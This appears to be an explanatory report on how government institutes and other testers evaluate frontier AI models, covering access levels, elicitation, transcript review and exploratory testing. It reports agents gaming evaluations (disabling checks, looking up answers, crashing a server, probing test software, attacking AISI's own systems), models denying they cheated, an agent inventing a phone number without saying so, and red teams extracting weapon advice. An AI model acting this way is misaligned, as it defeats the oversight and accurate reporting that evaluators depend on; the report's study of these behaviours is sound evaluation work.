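# Technical capacity in governments and civil society to explore frontier AI models

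## Who tests frontier models, and how

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at a given time. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their models before and after release. Since 2023, government institutes, non-profit organisations, university groups and other commercial firms have increasingly tested them too. These outside testers try to find out what a model can do, above all whether it could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon. They also check whether the developer's safeguards against such use work.

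Frontier models are general-purpose, unlike software built for one job. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) applies that term to models that can perform a variety of tasks, from writing text to operating a computer. These models learn from very large amounts of data and store what they learn in their weights, the numerical strengths of the connections inside their networks. The boundary of the frontier is a convention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets it at a year behind the state of the art, so an unchanged model can stop counting as frontier as newer models advance.

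Most people use AI models only through a system, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that combines one or more models with a chat window, content filters and web access. An agent is a model with tools and a goal that acts over many steps with little supervision. It might have a web browser and a program that runs code, and it chooses which to use next. Testing an agent takes more work than testing a chatbot because testers must judge a whole series of actions, not just an answer.

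### A test run from start to finish

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes Inspect, software for running tests on AI models. AISI's *Tutorial* for Inspect describes a test as having three parts: a dataset of problems, a solver that produces an answer to each, and a scorer that grades the answers. One sample dataset contains questions about computer security, such as how to store passwords safely, each with a reference answer. The tester writes a prompt telling the model to reply in a few words, as one expert to another. A language model then judges whether the reply matches the reference answer. By default, this is the same model that is being tested, but the tester can choose a different one.

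A test of an agent has the same parts, but the solver is a loop. The tutorial's example is a "capture the flag" exercise, a standard form of hacking practice. The tester puts the agent on a sandboxed Linux machine (one sealed off from everything else) and prompts it to find a hidden string of text. The agent has two tools, one for typing system commands and one for running Python code. It reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. In the example, it may submit up to three answers and exchange up to 30 messages before the run ends. The tester can also cap the time, the cost or the number of tokens (the pieces of text in which models read and write). The scorer then simply checks whether the hidden string appears in the submitted answer.

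A model's test score can change with its prompt, tools and budget. Testers call the work of finding a good combination elicitation. Ten government institutes set out rules for it in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a paper from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, or the Network). The main rule is to tune on one set of problems and report results on another. As a starting point, the Network suggests looking closely at two to five problems by hand, tuning on 70 to 80 per cent of the total, and keeping 20 to 30 per cent untouched for the final score.

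Using separate problems for exploration, tuning and reporting makes the reported score less precise. A tester with 100 problems might explore on 3, tune on 75 and report on 22. If the model solves half of those 22, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly 21 percentage points either way, too wide to distinguish a mediocre model from a rather good one. Larger problem sets and repeated attempts at each problem narrow the margin, but they take more money and computing.

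Even a precise score can mislead, so testers keep the transcript, a full record of what the model wrote and did, and the Network tells them to read it. An agent may pass by finding a solution file left on the machine, searching for the answers online, or switching off the check it was failing. It may fail because it misread the instructions, put the answer in the wrong format, or refused without saying so. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, and the transcript shows this only if the model mentions it. Bengio and colleagues concluded that reliable testing before release has become harder because models detect tests and exploit loopholes. Nobody can read thousands of transcripts, so testers use other models to scan them for refusals and cheating, and people check a sample of what the scanners report.

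### How far inside the tester can look

A tester with black-box access can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights, its activations (the values passing through the network as it works on a text) and its gradients (which show how small changes would shift the result). Casper and colleagues explained in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that white-box access lets testers mount stronger attacks, study how the model arrives at an answer, and fine-tune it (train it further). They also described "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents about how the developer trained and tested the model. They wanted auditors to state which access they had, because readers cannot interpret a result without knowing it.

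"Grey-box" access lies between black-box and white-box access, but papers define it differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for access to the logs, prompts and tool records of a product in use, with no view of the internals. According to that paper, an external regulator typically has only black-box access unless the company cooperates.

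Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so any group with enough hardware can have white-box access without asking permission. These models trail the best closed ones, but not by much. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. On hacking tasks, at least, that puts them within the one-year margin that Brundage and colleagues use to define the frontier.

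For closed models, the timing of access matters as much as its depth. Pre-deployment testing means testing a model before its developer releases it. Outsiders who must wait for the release test the commercial product, which Charnock and colleagues say causes three problems: safeguards hide the model's full capabilities, query limits can leave too little data for reliable statistics, and the public already has access to any dangerous capability the testers find. When safeguards make a model refuse to discuss a pathogen, the refusal shows only that they worked, and the model may still contain detailed information about it. Developers can fix this by giving testers a version with weaker safeguards. The testing centre in the US Commerce Department, now called CAISSI and formerly CAISI, frequently receives such versions. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of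 unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

### Why outsiders test at all

A model's developer knows it best, because it has the weights, the training data, the internal test results and the people who built it. But the developer also wants to sell the model, and the test results affect whether and when it can. Brundage and colleagues compare this to companies "checking their own homework", which other industries have tried with poor results. They point out that an outsider usually cannot tell from a published score the exact conditions under which the developer ran the test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad finding. Publishing everything would not solve this, since some details are properly confidential and most need an expert to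 interpret them. They propose that independent auditors see the confidential material and publish conclusions, much as accountants do. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that do this kind of assessment, such as Apollo Research and METR, and would presumably get more work under the proposal, but that does not weaken the point about developers' incentives.

According to Charnock and colleagues, outside testing risks leaking developers' secrets, and hosting evaluators takes up staff time. They think confidentiality agreements, restricted accounts and other practices from established industries can probably limit both problems.

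The idea that governments should do some of the measuring is older than the institutes that now do it. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, argued that AI kept surprising governments because they had no steady supply of information about it. Whittlestone was at Cambridge and Clark at Anthropic, so the proposal came partly from a developer. They distinguished measurement, which reduces uncertainty about some question, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement to detect changes. Their template was a 2019 NIST study that examined more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that many performed unequally across demographic groups.

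Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to build much of this capacity in-house. Officials who measure AI themselves can focus on the decisions ministers face, build skills that other departments can use, and depend less on contractors. Government could still pay universities or companies for parts of the work, provided it set the objectives and kept the core data and tools. Without such investment, Whittlestone and Clark predicted, the gap in knowledge between governments and companies would widen, hurried lawmaking would follow, and industry would fund measurement schemes that suited its own interests. They also warned that a government might set up a measurement body whose findings never reached policymakers.

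In a footnote that now looks dated, they wrote that governments would examine what was commercially available and would not seek more access than an ordinary customer gets. That was reasonable for biased facial recognition, because a government can measure the bias after the product goes on sale and then press the company to correct it, but it is much less reasonable for a model that might teach people to attack a power grid. *The Closing Window*, a 2026 paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, therefore calls for much more, including mandatory reporting of AI capabilities so that officials learn of dangerous models before release.

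Britain and the United States each founded a dedicated institute in 2023, the year of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. These were the first such institutes, and both later tested models before their release.

### The testers and the terms they work on

Government institutes can bring in specialists from security agencies, and the American institute can also run tests in classified settings. Non-profit evaluators such as METR specialise in testing models and researching how to test them, often by arrangement with the developer. University researchers mostly work with models that the public can buy or download, and they have devised many of the methods that other testers use. Commercial testing firms sell assessments to developers, or to businesses that want to know what they are buying. When the developer is the client, the tester's income depends on the company it is examining, and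 Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay for testing.

Most government testing rests on voluntary agreements. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which turned the American institute into CAISI in 2025, tasked it with making such agreements but gave it no power to compel anyone. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements, while OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs from 2024, so all five now take part (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*). In August, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking ability (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House did not disclose the framework's text, its metrics or the date on which companies would start, according to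 Wang (2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). In a further accord in September, the companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*).

An AI developer can usually influence when a model is tested, what the test covers and whether the findings are published. An Associated Press article, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), draws a comparison with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. A few jurisdictions have begun to write some practices for AI testing into law. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues note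 that it does not specify what this means in practice.

### What technical capacity means

Technical capacity lets a body run its own tests and interpret the results. The body needs skilled staff who can write a test, get the best out of a model and spot a false pass in a transcript. It also needs time, both days with the model and working hours afterwards. It needs enough computing to run thousands of attempts, and secure equipment, because a model without its safeguards would be dangerous if it leaked or were stolen. Finally, it needs a lasting mandate, so that the team and its tools survive a change of minister. The British institute advertises more than 100 technical staff, backed by substantial funding and computing. The American centre had no permanent legal standing as of May 2026, when Tom's Hardware reported that bills to provide it had not passed.

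The list excludes access to models because developers control it. An organization can have generous access but lack the capacity to use it, or have a strong team that is still waiting for a model.

General AI literacy is different from the ability to test frontier models. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* include a programme to teach "SI literacy" to schoolchildren and their teachers ("super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's name for AI). Such a programme may be worth having, but it does not produce people who can test an unreleased model for hacking skills. Using AI in public services does not produce them either. A tax office that answers letters with a chatbot learns whether the chatbot handles tax letters, and may well need careful tests even for that. It does not learn what the underlying model could do for someone with different intentions, better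 tools and a larger budget.

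## Exploratory testing and how it differs from fixed tests

In a fixed test, the tester sets the tasks and scoring rule in advance. In the hacking exercise described earlier, the agent either submits the hidden string or fails. In exploratory testing, the tester starts with a broad question, watches what the model does, and changes the questions as findings come in. AISI described something close to this in April 2026. It had put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform to see what the agent could learn about its surroundings. OpenClaw identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. AISI had tried to prevent this, so its staff presumably did not know which traces they had left and could not have listed them in an answer key.

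In practice, the two kinds of testing differ by degree. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) places tests on a scale with five levels: short questions with set answers, open-ended chat, agent tests that count only the outcome, agent tests whose records someone also analyses, and "open-world evaluations". In an open-world evaluation, an agent works on one long task, usually in a real setting, such as running a small shop with real customers. People may help it past obstacles unrelated to the skill being tested, and they judge the result mainly by reading the record. Of the published methods, this is probably the closest to exploratory testing, though the task usually stays the same throughout.

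### What a fixed test finds, and what it misses

Fixed tests let evaluators compare models. NAAIMES advises evaluators to grade every model's answers by the same criteria, though prompts may differ when the aim is to see each model's best performance. It also recommends preregistration, in which evaluators write and approve their experiments and draft the report before they start working with the model. This makes it harder to pick the analysis with the most striking result. Exploratory testing lacks this protection because the tester chooses each question after seeing the last answer.

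A fixed test finds only what its designers thought to score. NAAIMES warns that automatic grading pulls evaluators towards skills that a machine can grade easily, which may not be the skills they care about. A fixed test also stops separating the best models once they all score near the top. Anthropic has reported that its Mythos Preview model reached this point on many of the company's most objective tests.

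Kapoor and colleagues argue that scores on fixed tests can be too high or too low. They can be too high because developers can train on any task that is precise enough to score, and because test questions leak into training data. They can be too low because an agent that could do the job gets stuck on something incidental, such as a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots). Some experiments are also too expensive to run hundreds of times to get an average. Anthropic, for example, spent about $20,000 on one in which its agents built a C compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run.

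### Red teams and auditors

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. A New York Times account from May 2026, which The Indian Express carried, describes an ordinary day for AISI's red team, in which four experts tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make a biological weapon. The chatbot, which the newspaper did not name, refused at first but gave detailed instructions after they persisted. On another occasion, the team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The team tells the developer what it found, and the developer tries to fix the problem and reports back. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

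A red team explores, since each refusal shapes its next attempt, but it knows from the start what it wants the model to do. If skilled people got the advice in six hours, the safeguards can fail, regardless of how the model did on a refusal test. That result doesn't show how many people with less skill could do the same, or whether the advice would have helped a real attacker. To measure that help, evaluators run uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search.

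AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes two ways the institute's experts probe a model. In scenario-based probing, they follow steps they specified beforehand, such as the stages of a particular crime. In goal-based probing, which is much closer to exploratory testing, they start with a broad goal such as "make a lot of money" and see how far the model gets. Both methods take a lot of human effort, so experts cover fewer subjects than automated tests do and usually try each scenario only once.

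An audit against a standard checks whether a developer has met a list of requirements or its own claims. It can reveal a missing safeguard or an unsupported claim, but it will probably miss a danger that the standard does not mention. It also needs a standard that people have reason to trust, and in 2024 AISI thought the science of testing was too young for evaluators to certify any system as safe. Exploration is one way to learn what such a standard should contain.

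### An exploratory exercise, step by step

The exercise begins with a decision. France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) has published advice for evaluators who are short of time, computing, access or expertise. According to the summary in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), they should first settle which decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. Suppose a health ministry must decide whether to warn hospitals about a new model's hacking skills. It needs to know whether the model can break into a network like a hospital's. The testers can leave out a precise ranking of five models, which would be of little use to the ministry.

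INESIA's next piece of advice is to start with light tests, which quickly show whether there is anything worth a closer look. AISI was trying out a similar arrangement in 2024, with three tiers:

- Automated tests, which take a few days to run.
- One to two weeks of work that includes tailored prompts, a close look at some successes and failures, and some expert red teaming.
- Several weeks of full red teaming, sometimes with an uplift study.

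A worrying or surprising result in one tier of tests triggered the next tier. The weakness of this approach is that a light test can miss something. A model may score low only because the tester wrote a poor prompt, and then nobody looks further. AISI called it an open question how far the lighter tests could replace the more intensive ones. For serious decisions, it seems wise to explore a few results that raised no concern as well as the alarming ones.

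Next the testers read transcripts. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by staff of AISI, the American centre, METR and other bodies, suggests how to choose them. A random sample helps, and so does looking where something seems off, such as a success in suspiciously few steps, a model that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones, or a run that stopped at its limit. Testers should read some transcripts in full. For others, it may be enough to read the beginning and end, or the few messages around an interesting moment.

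In one example, Dubois and colleagues ran agents on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions, with ten attempts at each. The scores were unexpectedly low. When they read some of the failed runs, they found that agents had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or had stopped halfway. They suspected that refusals, rather than a lack of skill, explained some of the failures.

To check it, they first searched the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few cases, but reading the transcripts showed that models word their refusals in many ways, and some clear refusals contained none of these terms. They then had a language model sort each run into one of four categories: no refusal, partial refusal with real progress, avoidance without an open refusal, and persistent refusal. They tried this scanner on ten transcripts, then on ten more,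 and noticed that it sometimes continued the hacking task instead of grading it. They rewrote its instructions, then checked its labels against a person's.

Once the testers have a plausible guess about the problem, they change something and run the model again. If refusals seem to be the problem, they might reword the task or ask the developer for a version with weaker safeguards. If "command not found" keeps appearing in the transcript, they install the missing program. They might also raise the computing budget, but that alone can lift the score, so it is better not to change everything at once. NAAIMES asks evaluators to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. If the score rises after the change, that is some evidence for the guess. If it does not, the testers return to the transcripts with a new guess.

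Exploratory testing has no natural end, which is another reason to settle beforehand which decision it will inform. Testers can stop and write up their findings when no likely result would change that decision. INESIA wants any report to state its limits. For exploratory testing, that means at least saying what the testers tried, how many runs they read and how they chose them, where a person helped the model, and which explanations they did not rule out. The report should also separate what they observed from what they measured. Dubois and colleagues say that exploration alone is not rigorous evidence, and that a claim about a trend needs statistics across many transcripts.

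According to AISI, the Network's members agreed in February 2026 that evaluators should do quality checks such as transcript analysis even when resources are limited.

### What AISI found in 6,390 transcripts

AISI usually reports a pass rate, the share of tasks that a model solves. In a case study from October 2025, it also examined transcripts of the attempts behind its pass rates. Nine models had attempted each of 71 hacking tasks ten times, which produced 6,390 transcripts, many of them more than 10,000 words long. Staff read only a selection of failed runs from ten tasks and noted what looked odd. They then wrote programs to measure message lengths and count tool calls across all 6,390 transcripts, and had a language model search a smaller set for particular statements.

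The clearest problem was with a model that the study calls B4, which did almost nothing except refuse in about 30 per cent of its runs. It kept submitting apologies through the tool meant for answers until the run ended. In 710 attempts it called the tool 60,000 times. The scoring program recorded these runs as failures, just as it would for a model that had tried but lacked the skill. Another model, B5, set off the developer's usage-policy warning in 31 per cent of its runs.

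Other models tried for a while, then stopped using their tools and declared the task impossible, asked the user for help or summarised their progress. For some models, 20 to 60 per cent of the messages in the unsolved runs that AISI scanned contained such statements. AISI also noticed that two models hardly used their reasoning mode, even though AISI had set reasoning to "high". A reader who saw only the pass rates would have assumed that the scores reflected high reasoning effort.

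These findings weakened AISI's conclusions. It could no longer say whether B4 was able to do the tasks it had failed, because it had not fixed the refusals and run the tasks again. In terms of the exercise above, AISI made a guess but did not test it. AISI also admits that its readers followed no strict procedure and that it only spot-checked the scanner's results. Scanning 90 long transcripts for one statement cost about £30, so scanning all 6,390 would cost about £2,100 at the same rate. A person still had to read some of the transcripts to decide what to scan for.

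### When a pass is not a pass

Evaluators can also correct scores that are too high by reading the test records. Hamin and Edelman, writing for the American centre in December 2025, searched the records of its past agent tests for cheating. They define cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators built it, which makes the result invalid, whether or not the model meant to cheat. They found three tests that models had passed in this way.

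| Test | What the model did | Runs passed by cheating (at least) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | Looked up a later version of the software that contained the repair | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Switched off a check in the code so that it passed | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (attacking a server through a named flaw) | Crashed the server without using the flaw | 4.8% |

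Most of these figures would barely change a score. CVE-Bench is an exception because CAISI's results covered only 15 tasks, and CAISI reports that several models found the same loopholes in some of them. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a flaw that would send the server into an endless loop. Instead, it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, and the scoring program recorded a success. A ranking based on such tasks partly measures which models found the loophole, and it penalises models that did what the evaluators wanted.

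Failed attempts were much more common. Every model in the Cybench results tried at least once to guess the hidden string from clues in the task, and none succeeded.

*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (CAISI, 2025) describes the review tool that the centre used to find these cases. Three language models read each transcript alongside a list of known cheats, with examples, and a description of the intended solution. Each model rates its confidence that the run involved cheating from 1 to 10, and the tool flags the run when the average reaches 5. People then checked every successful case before the centre reported it. The percentages are minimums because people could not check the cases that the tool missed.

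In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked on its hacking tasks sometimes tried to cheat without being prompted. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target, or probed the testing software to try to make it leak the answer. The share of runs with cheating attempts ranged from 7.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The American table counts successes rather than attempts, so the British figures do not show that cheating has become many times more common.

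In one of AISI's cases, the institute had accidentally misconfigured a task so that nobody could solve it. The model kept trying, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing system, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, though AISI thinks it could have succeeded against a less secure system. The run would have scored zero, the same as an ordinary failure, so the score alone would not have revealed the attempt.

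When AISI asked models whether they had cheated, they did not reliably admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not a much better guide. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, a paper from May 2026, had recommended close attention to this reasoning because intent often appears there before any action reflects it. On AISI's tasks, however, the models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and sometimes considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. Testers therefore have to check the models' actions. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated those results.

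The evidence conflicts on whether more capable models cheat more. CAISI's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* cites researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic who built impossible versions of common tests, which models could pass only by cheating. They found that more capable models generally cheated more. AISI saw no clear trend and thinks the details of how a developer trains a model matter a good deal. The two groups used different tasks and models, so both may be right.

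### Is exploration only anecdote?

Sceptics can fairly object that exploratory testing produces anecdotes. Kapoor and colleagues, who favour open-world evaluations, acknowledge that these typically have a sample of one, follow no standard and are hard to reproduce. Two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents, so the results cannot be used to rank models. When people help the agent, it is harder to tell what it achieved alone. Defenders usually reply that a fixed test can measure only what somebody has already thought of, and that exploration produces the hypotheses to test.

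Their own experiment is a good case for trying both. They asked an agent, OpenClaw running on Claude Opus 4.6, to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They were more interested in the paperwork (certificates, a privacy policy, Apple's forms and the review) than in the programming. The agent wrote and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The evaluators counted only one instance of help as the agent's own fault, when it lost track of a password it already had. The run cost about $1,000. The agent spent only $25 of that on building and submitting the app, and almost all the rest on checking whether Apple had replied.

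A fixed test would have recorded a pass, but the logs showed that the agent had made up a phone number to fill in Apple's form. It had asked the evaluators for help with the password during the same run, but not with the phone number.

The agent invented a phone number once, on one form, so this case cannot show how often the model invents information or whether it does so more than other models. It may not even reflect a settled habit, because the evaluators had told the agent that they would count avoidable requests for help, and they suspect that this encouraged it to keep quiet. But a single case can show that something is possible. The agent's app is in the store, so an agent can get an app through Apple's review almost unaided. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before they published, and they did not need an average over hundreds of runs to make that warning useful.

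The invented phone number also suggests a fixed test. Testers could give several models a hundred forms that each ask for something the agent does not know, tell the agent in half the runs that questions will count against it, and count how often it invents an answer. This would give a rate for each model, allow comparison between them and test the evaluators' suspicion. The experiment ended before this step, so it offers only a hypothesis about invented data, and the reply to the sceptic holds only if somebody runs this test.

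The testing firm Scale AI saw in its records that models were looking up test answers on Hugging Face, a website that hosts many AI tests. To measure the effect, it blocked the site, and performance fell by about 15 per cent. The American centre, CAISI, used what it had read in its own records to repair its tests. Its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that the old CVE-Bench instructions did not tell models that they had to use the named flaw. They also banned looking up further information, although human security researchers would normally download and study the software's source code. The new instructions allow the source code, forbid published attack code and count a crashed server as a failure. They also reduced false alarms from the centre's review tool.

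AISI may also have turned a more serious finding into a fixed test. In July 2026, agents in one of its hacking tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, including a supply-chain attack, which targets software that other people rely on. In September, AISI published a new evaluation that measures how often models do this in simulations. The timing suggests that the incident prompted the evaluation. In those simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks more often than the company's earlier models, which AISI could not have learned from the incident alone.

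## Why access to a model is not enough

AISI could run all nine of the models behind its 6,390 transcripts, but it learned about the refusals only because its staff read some of the runs and paid to scan others. Cases like this support a general argument that access to models does not by itself produce public understanding. It has three premises:

- The public learns what a model does only from testing that someone carries out and reports.
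- Informative testing needs skill, time and computing.
- Access to a model supplies none of these.

If all three premises are true, giving more people access to a model teaches the public nothing until somebody studies it. Each premise is roughly right but needs some qualification.

### How the public finds out

People also learn about models by using them, and sometimes from accidents. In September 2026, Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. But the breach had happened in June, and a single breach doesn't show how often agents do such things or which other models would. Everyday use reveals even less about dangerous skills, because few people ask a model to attack a network and the safeguards should stop those who do. Testing is therefore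 almost the only way to learn about such skills.

The testers also have to report what they find. A former State Department official who led its AI diplomacy recalls in Just Security that the American centre tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated. In Britain, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) was its first public analysis of the gap between open and closed models, although the institute had measured that gap internally through most of 2025.

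Outsiders may not even know which models a government is testing. When a member of Parliament asked in January 2026 which developers had given AISI early access to their latest models, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee also had trouble getting a meeting with AISI, which it requested in July for an inquiry into AI and work. Its chair, Liam Byrne, complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), a letter to AISI's director, that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

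Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A detailed account of how to make a model attack networks would help attackers, and a government can act on a finding without publishing it. But the public learns nothing from even a good test if the results are never published.

### Available and accessible

Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, distinguish between a part of an AI system being available and being accessible. A model's weights, for example, become available when the developer releases them. They are accessible to a particular person only if that person can use them, which depends on three conditions:

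- Resourcing, meaning the hardware and money to store, run and adapt the model.
- Technical usability, meaning some workable way to operate it, such as a chat window or an API (a connection through which other programs send the model requests).
- Utility, meaning how much the model can do for that person's purpose. Thin documentation, for instance, limits what a researcher can learn from it.

Resourcing is the easiest of these to price. Anyone running a model has to fit its weights into the memory of specialised chips. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and they fill 405 gigabytes at one byte each. Solaiman and colleagues put the minimum for running it at eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost at least $200,000 at early-2025 prices, before servers and maintenance. Running the model at its original precision, with the longest texts it can take in,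 requires twelve chips, which cost about $300,000.

Open models have grown since then. Chen (2026) reported in *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* that DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and Moonshot's Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would fill about 21 of Nvidia's larger H200 chips, which would cost nearly $700,000 at the 2025 price of $32,000 each. Storing each parameter in less than a byte would lower the cost but might reduce performance.

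A tester that only wants to send prompts can pay much less by using a model hosted on another company's chips. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long hacking run of 100 million tokens cost $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. But the tester gives up some control, because the host can change the model without notice. A tester with its own copy can keep the same version for years and examine its internal workings.

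Good usability can also mislead, because a chat window may hide the filters between the user and the model.

Solaiman and colleagues wrote about decisions to release models, and their three conditions apply to any use, including misuse. An organization could meet all three and still have only a working model. To test the model, the organization also needs a question worth asking, a task that would answer it, and someone who can tell a real pass from a false one.

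### What a developer can grant

Developers can give outsiders much more than the ability to send prompts. Charnock and colleagues divide external access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time to test it.

Model access ranges from black-box to white-box. Even black-box access may include a version of the model that its developer never trained to refuse, snapshots from different stages of training, and the model's written reasoning. Access to information covers the training data, the developer's internal test results, and how it deploys and safeguards the model. At the low end, the developer might offer only an assurance, as when OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict its own. At the high end, it shares full internal reports and red-team transcripts.

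The time evaluators get also varies widely. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators can often find only obvious weaknesses in one to three weeks. In that time, they have to rely on existing tools and usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. But during a longer evaluation, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version different from the one the evaluators tested.

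Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safeguards | Mostly outlines, such as topics left out of the training data, with more detail on safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
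| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and the responses of safety filters | Adds the methods behind internal tests and the settings the model runs under | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients and the safety filters themselves | Adds full internal reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Step-changes in ability, when the release depends on the result |

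They match these levels to the three standards the EU's code mentions: best practice, the state of the art, and "more innovative" methods. They think developers could readily provide AL2. They said that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried the white-box access of AL3 on a closed model.

A developer can include time with a model as part of access, but the evaluator must supply the experts to use it. Twenty days of access therefore don't guarantee twenty days of work. Charnock and colleagues assume that the evaluator's staffing stays constant, so that a longer window means more expert hours, but a ministry with no experts would gain none. They also point out that extra information is less valuable when the window is short, because evaluators have no time to read it.

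### Open weights as a test case

Anyone may download an open-weight model. If access were enough, thorough public assessments of these models should come from all over the world.

A few bodies have produced much of the public record on dangerous skills. The American centre evaluated DeepSeek's earlier models in 2025 and then Kimi K2 Thinking that November. In 2026 it published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, the second 21 pages long. AISI published its comparison of open and closed models in July 2026, and that month the two institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3. Companies also publish a good deal. Several commercial rankings had already placed Kimi K3 when Chen reported its launch, and TNW's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation from outside government that found GLM-5.2 far behind on safety. This is not a full count, since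 university groups also study open models, but it suggests that detailed work on what a model could do for an attacker is harder to produce than a ranking.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows what such work takes. CAISI ran the model on rented chips with the settings its developer recommends, then reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly. It committed to its tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones with the most striking results. Two of the nine tests were non-public. CAISI had built one of these, PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language.

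DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was then roughly two months old. CAISI's figures match this on some tests but not on others.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 91% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 95% | 96% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking, compiled by CAISI) | 46% | 32% (estimated from some of the tasks) |
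| PortBench (non-public programming test) | 60% | 44% |

Anyone with the weights could have run the two well-known tests at the top and reached the same conclusion as DeepSeek. CAISI found the difference because it had its own tests. Across all nine tests, it judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be similar to OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

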